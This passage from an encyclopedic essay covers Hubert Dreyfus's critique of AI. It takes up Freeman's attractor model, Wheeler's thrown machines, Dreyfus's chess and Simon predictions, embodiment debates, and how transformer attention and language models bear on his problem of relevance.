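In March 1986, Dreyfus gave a talk at MIT's AI laboratory on why its researchers should study *Being and Time*. The same year, Rodney Brooks published his argument that "the best model of the world is the world itself", which is close to what Dreyfus had written in 1972. Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but said Dreyfus was right about the importance of the body. Dreyfus compared Brooks's robots to ants because they had no intentional arc. Brooks then began a humanoid robot, Cog, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dreyfus says it achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress had been slower than expected and blamed a lack of graduate students.

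Agre and Chapman's Pengi grew partly out of the discussion after the talk. Pengi picked out blocks by their current role, which Agre called "deictic representation". Dreyfus thought this captured something of how equipment shows up in use, but a rule still dictated kicking a block. "No skill is involved and no learning takes place", he wrote, calling the approach a dead end.

He was more hopeful about the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who spent years studying perception in alert, moving rabbits. Freeman's model of the olfactory bulb, a brain region that handles smell, works roughly as follows.

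1. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. The success strengthens connections between neurons in the bulb that were active together.
2. When the hungry rabbit meets a similar smell again, the whole bulb bursts into activity. Freeman found that every neuron takes part, so no small group of cells has the job of detecting carrots.
3. The activity tends towards one of several characteristic patterns, as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever hollow it starts in. These patterns are attractors. The states from which activity moves towards a given attractor form its basin of attraction.
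4. The resulting pattern readies the rabbit to eat the carrot or carry it off. If the action goes badly, the activity jumps to another attractor.
5. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the existing patterns shift a little.

The ball is a simplification, because Freeman's attractors are chaotic. The activity goes on varying irregularly within a pattern and doesn't come to rest.

Dreyfus liked the model because the smell only selects a basin, and then its trace disappears. The bulb contains no description of a carrot for the rest of the brain to look up. The fifth step also resembles the intentional arc, since one new experience changes the significance of everything else, whereas a computer can usually add an item to memory without changing the others.

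The model also suggested how someone could move towards a goal without representing it. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the player giving the clues has to know where the object is, but a river reaches the valley without a guide because the slope of the ground determines which way it flows. Dreyfus thought that a tennis player's brain might settle into an attractor in much the same way, and that she would feel this as tension easing. He accepted that an attractor is a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action.

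Freeman did not claim to know in detail how changes in connections produce attractors. Dreyfus thought the model also needed a way for the rabbit to learn from expected rewards how to approach and eat the carrot. Freeman had programmed the model on a computer, but in 2007 Dreyfus left open whether such a program could produce intelligent behaviour.

### Wheeler's reply

Michael Wheeler agrees that absorbed action needs no representations, but thinks they have a role when something goes wrong. Heidegger used the term "un-ready-to-hand" for a state between smooth use and detached inspection, in which a tool breaks or an obstacle blocks the way and a person has a practical problem to solve. Wheeler suggests that people in this state rely on action-oriented representations, which are specific to the task, centred on their own bodies and tied to the present context. Someone crossing a cluttered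 room might represent a chair just as a region to avoid, slightly to the left, without representing its size or exact position. Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that represents obstacles in roughly this way.

Dreyfus called this a step back towards symbolic AI. He argued that a system with many such representations must still determine which are relevant. Wheeler's *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies* answers that this leads to a regress only if the system uses representations to specify its context. It can avoid doing so if each of its mechanisms starts only when the right input is present. Wheeler calls these mechanisms "thrown machines", after Heidegger's idea that we find ourselves "thrown" into a world that already matters to us.

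His example is a robot from 1994, whose control system Harvey and colleagues produced by artificial evolution. It had to approach triangles but not rectangles in widely varying light. The robot had two light sensors, placed so that the sloping edge of a triangle usually gave a low reading in one and a high reading in the other. This combination made it drive straight ahead, and other readings made it turn. It never had to search through stored facts for the relevant ones. This robot had no representations, but Wheeler argues that other thrown machines, such as the obstacle-avoiding robot, contain representations and still avoid the regress.

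Wheeler seems to be right that representations don't by themselves bring back the regress. But the triangle robot worked in an arena its designers had chosen, and he grants that it would presumably fail where other things had sloping edges. Dreyfus had found the same limitation in Pengi. Wheeler therefore distinguishes staying focused on what matters within a context from switching to a new context, and claims that thrown machines explain only the first.

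Erik Rietveld, another philosopher in the debate, doubts that the two can be separated. He cites patients with utilization behaviour, a disorder that may lead them to start making a bed in someone else's house just because it is there. They make the bed competently, but they aren't responding to what matters in their situation. Wheeler replies that in these patients the mechanism is faulty, or has lost its link to whatever normally prepares it. But he admits that he has no theory of where one context ends and another begins.

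Dreyfus offers an explanation of how we switch between situations. Other familiar situations, he says, remain at the edge of our awareness and can draw our attention, much as someone facing a house feels drawn to walk round to the back. In Freeman's model, the arrangement of attractors collapses and re-forms with every sniff, and Dreyfus thinks something similar happens in people with each shift of attention. Wheeler asks which comes first. If the shift of attention makes the attractors re-form, Dreyfus hasn't explained the shift, and if the re-forming causes the shift, he hasn't explained why the system settles into the relevant attractor. Wheeler admits that his own proposal, which relies on many parts of the brain continually influencing one another, has the same gap. Neither can yet explain why a teacher notices a faint smell of smoke and stops the lesson.

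### Life without bodily presence

In *On the Internet* (2001), Dreyfus applied these ideas to people who interact through screens. He thought distance learning could make students competent but not expert, because expertise takes emotional involvement and a student alone at a computer risks little by being wrong, whereas in a classroom the teacher and other students see the mistake. Apprentices also pick up a master's style by working alongside him, much of which is never put into words. He argued that people on video can't move around to get a better grip on a situation or share the mood of a room. He also thought that trust depends on having been in the same room as someone who could have hurt or humiliated us and didn't. These claims are stronger for some skills than for others. If a being without a body could master chess, a person should be able to master it online, where losing still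 hurts. But a nurse needs to be at the bedside to learn how to handle patients.

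## What the argument implies for human-level machine intelligence

Dreyfus's predictions about machines became bolder as he moved away from the programs he had examined at RAND. His most cautious prediction was that symbolic programs would stall because nobody could write down what makes a fact relevant. In 1988 he added that a learning network will generalise as people do only if it shares their needs and has a body like theirs. By 2007 he was saying that the detailed models of human bodies and brains such a machine would need "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

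Programs with hand-written common sense failed, which bore out the first prediction. Dreyfus's claims about learning networks have proved less accurate, although he was much more sympathetic to networks than to symbolic AI.

### What a network would have to share with people

By 1956 Frank Rosenblatt had trained a perceptron, a simple neural network, to sort patterns without giving it rules. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published proofs that single-layer perceptrons could compute certain functions only if they were impractically large. The proofs didn't cover networks with more layers, but most researchers gave up on networks anyway. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus partly blamed a philosophical prejudice for analysing everything into elements. By then networks were back in fashion, and the brothers thought they might simply be getting "a deserved chance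 to fail".

They also saw that success would suggest people can behave intelligently in a domain without having a theory of it. Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network on family relationships without telling it about generations or nationalities. Some of its units came to respond roughly to those features, but most responded to nothing anyone could name. Teaching a network one more association can also change what its units respond to, so the units can't serve as the fixed list of basic features that Leibniz or a symbolic programmer would want.

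The Dreyfus brothers mainly doubted whether neural networks could generalise as people do. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 may continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one, then two, then three. Both answers are correct, but people tend to agree on which is more natural. A designer can build a network that finds only the continuations she has in mind, but then the common sense is hers, and the network won't adapt to a context she didn't foresee. The brothers suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. To learn this from its own experience rather than from a trainer, it would also need our desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

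The condition about a trainer is important because a trainer might pass on human associations to a machine that has never lived a human life. Dreyfus left this condition out in 2007, when he wrote that even a computer version of Freeman's brain model would need a detailed description of a body and motivations like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. That is a stronger claim, because a machine might act intelligently in our world without generalising exactly as we do. He offered little to explain why nobody could produce such a description, beyond a jibe at "the wild imaginations of a Ray Kurzweil or Bill Joy".

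### The first-step fallacy

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, forecasts a "singularity", a point in this century when machine intelligence far exceeds ours and transforms human life. In 2012 Dreyfus said that people waiting for the singularity were committing the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. He took the name from Bar-Hillel and compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by going on.

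Dreyfus had made much the same objection in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and saw no reason why researchers could not eventually reach the human end. Dreyfus replied with the example of the alchemists, who had managed to distil quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

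Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but in the same paper he inferred from the difficulties of the time that "the boundary is near", and early difficulties don't guarantee later failure. Whether a method keeps working as the problems get harder is better evidence. Hand-written rules didn't, whereas learned networks have done so over a very wide range of problems. *AI prediction case study 2*, a retrospective on the 1965 paper, concludes that computer scientists should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be partly right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued.

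Dreyfus also saw something religious in the singularity, because its believers hoped to escape ageing and death by turning themselves into information. He recommended facing up to having a body that dies, and perhaps even enjoying it. That hope may explain why some people find the forecasts attractive, but it has no bearing on whether they are accurate.

### Simon's predictions

In 1965, Dreyfus criticized Herbert Simon's forecasts. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or statements about programs.

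Eight years later, Dreyfus found little progress. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and he reported that no program could play even amateur chess. In mathematics, a geometry program had produced a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus found the proof attributed to Pappus, around AD 300, although the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had praised it as new and said the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice it.

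Simon's deadline passed in 1967 with none of his four predictions fulfilled. Two have since come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AI has now helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Most psychological theories are still not programs, and critics disagree about the value of computer music. Simon was badly wrong about the timing, but Dreyfus's criticism of the timing gave no reason to think that the goals were out of reach.

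### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The loss showed that his 1965 report on the state of computer chess was already out of date. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur, so the loss didn't show that the program was strong.

Journalists later connected the defeat with a claim Dreyfus had never made. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, quote a 1997 Newsweek report that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. They trace this to his sentence describing a single past game, which the ten-year-old won. The day after Deep Blue's victory, Daniel Dennett said on television that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus, on the same programme,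 replied that he had always said chess is a formal game that computers could in principle play at world-champion level.

This is only partly true. The 1965 paper says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit, but it also lists chess among the "uncomputable games". Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning by considering two ways a computer might play. It could follow every line of play to the end, but Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. Or it could use a mathematical shortcut, as a computer can in nim.

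In nim, players take turns removing matches from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. The winning method is to write the size of each row in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. If the rows have 3, 4 and 5 matches (011, 100 and 101), the computer takes two from the row of three, leaving 001, 100 and 101. Nobody knew of a shortcut like this for chess, so programmers had to rely on rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine.

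Dreyfus thought that this would fail too. To evaluate a position, a program must determine which pieces are in danger. That depends on what defends them, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer uses a simple definition of danger, the program plays crudely. If she keeps refining the definition, he argued, the program eventually loops. The limits of such a program would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". Dennett overstated what Dreyfus had said, and Dreyfus himself understated it thirty years later.

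Deep Blue showed that a program could escape this dilemma. It scored positions by explicit rules and made up for their crudeness by looking far ahead. It also stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favored moves that had worked for strong players in the same position. Martin and Williams regard this as an option Dreyfus had overlooked, because it let a machine draw on experts' skill without requiring them to express it as rules. They see a resemblance to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 that chess programs don't need records of human play, by reaching a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself.

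### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus's views on chess were part of a wider classification of intelligent activity. In 1965 he divided such activity into four areas and held that digital computers could handle only two, the associationistic and the simple formal.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1965 | Machines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Routine |
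| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Language and image models do all of these, though they still make odd mistakes |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, theorems in fields with a decision procedure | Programmable | Routine |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in fields without a decision procedure | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players and contribute to major proofs |

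For complex formal activities, Dreyfus recommended pairing people with computers. A chess player who had "zeroed in" on an interesting possibility could leave the machine to count out the alternatives. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test of this division of labour. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

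According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Dreyfus would have expected a person to give much of the direction, as Alpöge did, but he had reserved contributions like Claude's for the human partner.

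Dreyfus's verdict on non-formal activities was the firmest of the four and has proved the most clearly mistaken. He wrote that machines capable of them "could not be digital computers". He relied on Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions".

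That describes a modern neural network well, except that the network runs on digital hardware. Dreyfus was right that these tasks needed a different organisation but, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion, he underestimated what a machine working in discrete steps could do.

### Competence without a human body

Admirers of Dreyfus can still claim modern AI as a victory for him. Components' essay *Building Heideggerian AI* does so with the example of strawberries. Symbolic programmers tried to list the features that identify a strawberry, whereas a neural network learns to recognise one from many examples. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, likewise finds strong similarities between neural networks and the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowing, which is knowledge that people use but can't fully state.

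*Components* goes too far in crediting Dreyfus with helping to lay the philosophical foundations of deep learning. Rosenblatt was training perceptrons years before Dreyfus wrote about AI, and he took his ideas from research on the brain. Still, the success of learned networks is strong evidence for Dreyfus's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require anyone to write down the rules first.

It is also evidence against his claims about the body. Claude doesn't get tired or hungry, and it didn't need a model of a human body to contribute to the Riemann proof. Dreyfus could reply that mathematics is formal, and that he had already accepted that a being without a body could master chess. Ordinary conversation would be harder for him to dismiss, because it was one of his main examples of an activity that depends on a human sense of relevance.

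Robots might seem a better test, since they have to act in the physical world. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert singled out this claim for ridicule, and robot arms now play ping-pong against people.

Newer systems learn more general skills. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes OpenVLA and pi-0, two models trained on recordings of real robots to match what a robot sees and is told to do with the movements it makes. The paper treats having a body as part of intelligence, and calls this training a real advance because the models learn from physical movement as well as text. These robots give some support to the idea that acting in the world is a good way to learn about it, but not to the idea that a learner needs human desires or a body that feels pain, because they learn without either.

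In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) propose a weaker requirement than embodiment. They argue that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and what they are about. A body provides that connection, but they think a system could get it in other ways. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes the related argument that we can't understand human intelligence without considering the human body, but that this is no reason to tie the general notion of intelligence to one kind of body.

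Dreyfus sometimes accepted this himself. Components quotes his hope that networks unlike our brains would make "exciting new generalizations and add to our intelligence". On this view, the need for a human body limits how closely a machine can resemble us, but not necessarily how capable it can become.

### Relevance in language models

The 1988 condition about trainers suggests how a machine without a body might acquire human common sense. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies. Whether that is enough depends partly on how the models deal with relevance.

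Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around a calculation called attention. Take Bar-Hillel's story, in which John finds his toy box in the pen. When the network processes "pen", it compares that word with the words before it and gives each a score *s*. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word *j* = e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>s</sup> over all the words compared)

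If "toy", "box" and "John" were the only words and scored 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network would mix information from the three words in those proportions into its representation of "pen". A real model does this many times with different ways of scoring, all learned in training.

The network uses no frame to select which words to consider, so the regress of frames never starts. It can process everything in its input because the input is limited and each comparison takes only simple arithmetic. Dreyfus thought that considering everything was hopeless for a program with a large store of facts. Like other neural networks, the model also doesn't have to look up what it has learned about playpens.

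Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that this avoids the problem Dreyfus found in symbolic AI. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue that it works so well because much of the meaning of language is embedded in common patterns of use, which a model can pick up from text. The model then acquires much of what Dreyfus called the background, the know-how that lets people see what matters without stating it.

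In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt denies that this amounts to understanding. He distinguishes context, which includes the situations in which people use words, from co-text, which is only the surrounding text. The computer scientist Christopher Manning pointed out that someone who has never seen a shehnai learns something about the word from hearing that it is like an Indian oboe. Durt replies that this helps only because the person already understands some of the other words, and that babies find meaning in shared situations before they know any words. A language model has only co-text, though Durt concedes that co-text can compensate remarkably well for missing context.

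Language models sometimes miss what is relevant, much as Dreyfus would have predicted. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) compares how people and language models answer a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch. The models answered the new version very differently from people. The paper attributes such failures partly to "overshadowing", in which a familiar discussion is so dominant that models give the old answer even when a small change has made it nonsensical. But the paper also predicts that models will soon match people on the new puzzle, so this failure would be a poor example of a permanent limit.

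Other followers of Heidegger put less weight on mistakes. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) returns to John Haugeland's view that understanding requires "giving a damn", which includes being able to take responsibility. Shakeri, too, thinks language models lack care, Heidegger's term for the way a person's own life is at stake in what she does. A model may give one interpretation a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, but Shakeri thinks it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment rather than a calculation of the odds.

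Dreyfus said that a machine needs human concerns to act intelligently in our world. Shakeri largely gives up that claim by granting that the engineering has succeeded, though it may well be true that nothing matters to a language model. The question then becomes what a machine is doing when it performs a task, and better performance can't answer it.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) stays closer to Dreyfus. It argues that models hallucinate, or fluently state falsehoods, because they have no grounding in a lived world. This links the absence of care to a measurable fault. The explanation will look doubtful if researchers greatly reduce hallucination in models that still have no needs and no body, but Dreyfus's claim about human concerns will gain some support if the fault persists through every other improvement.
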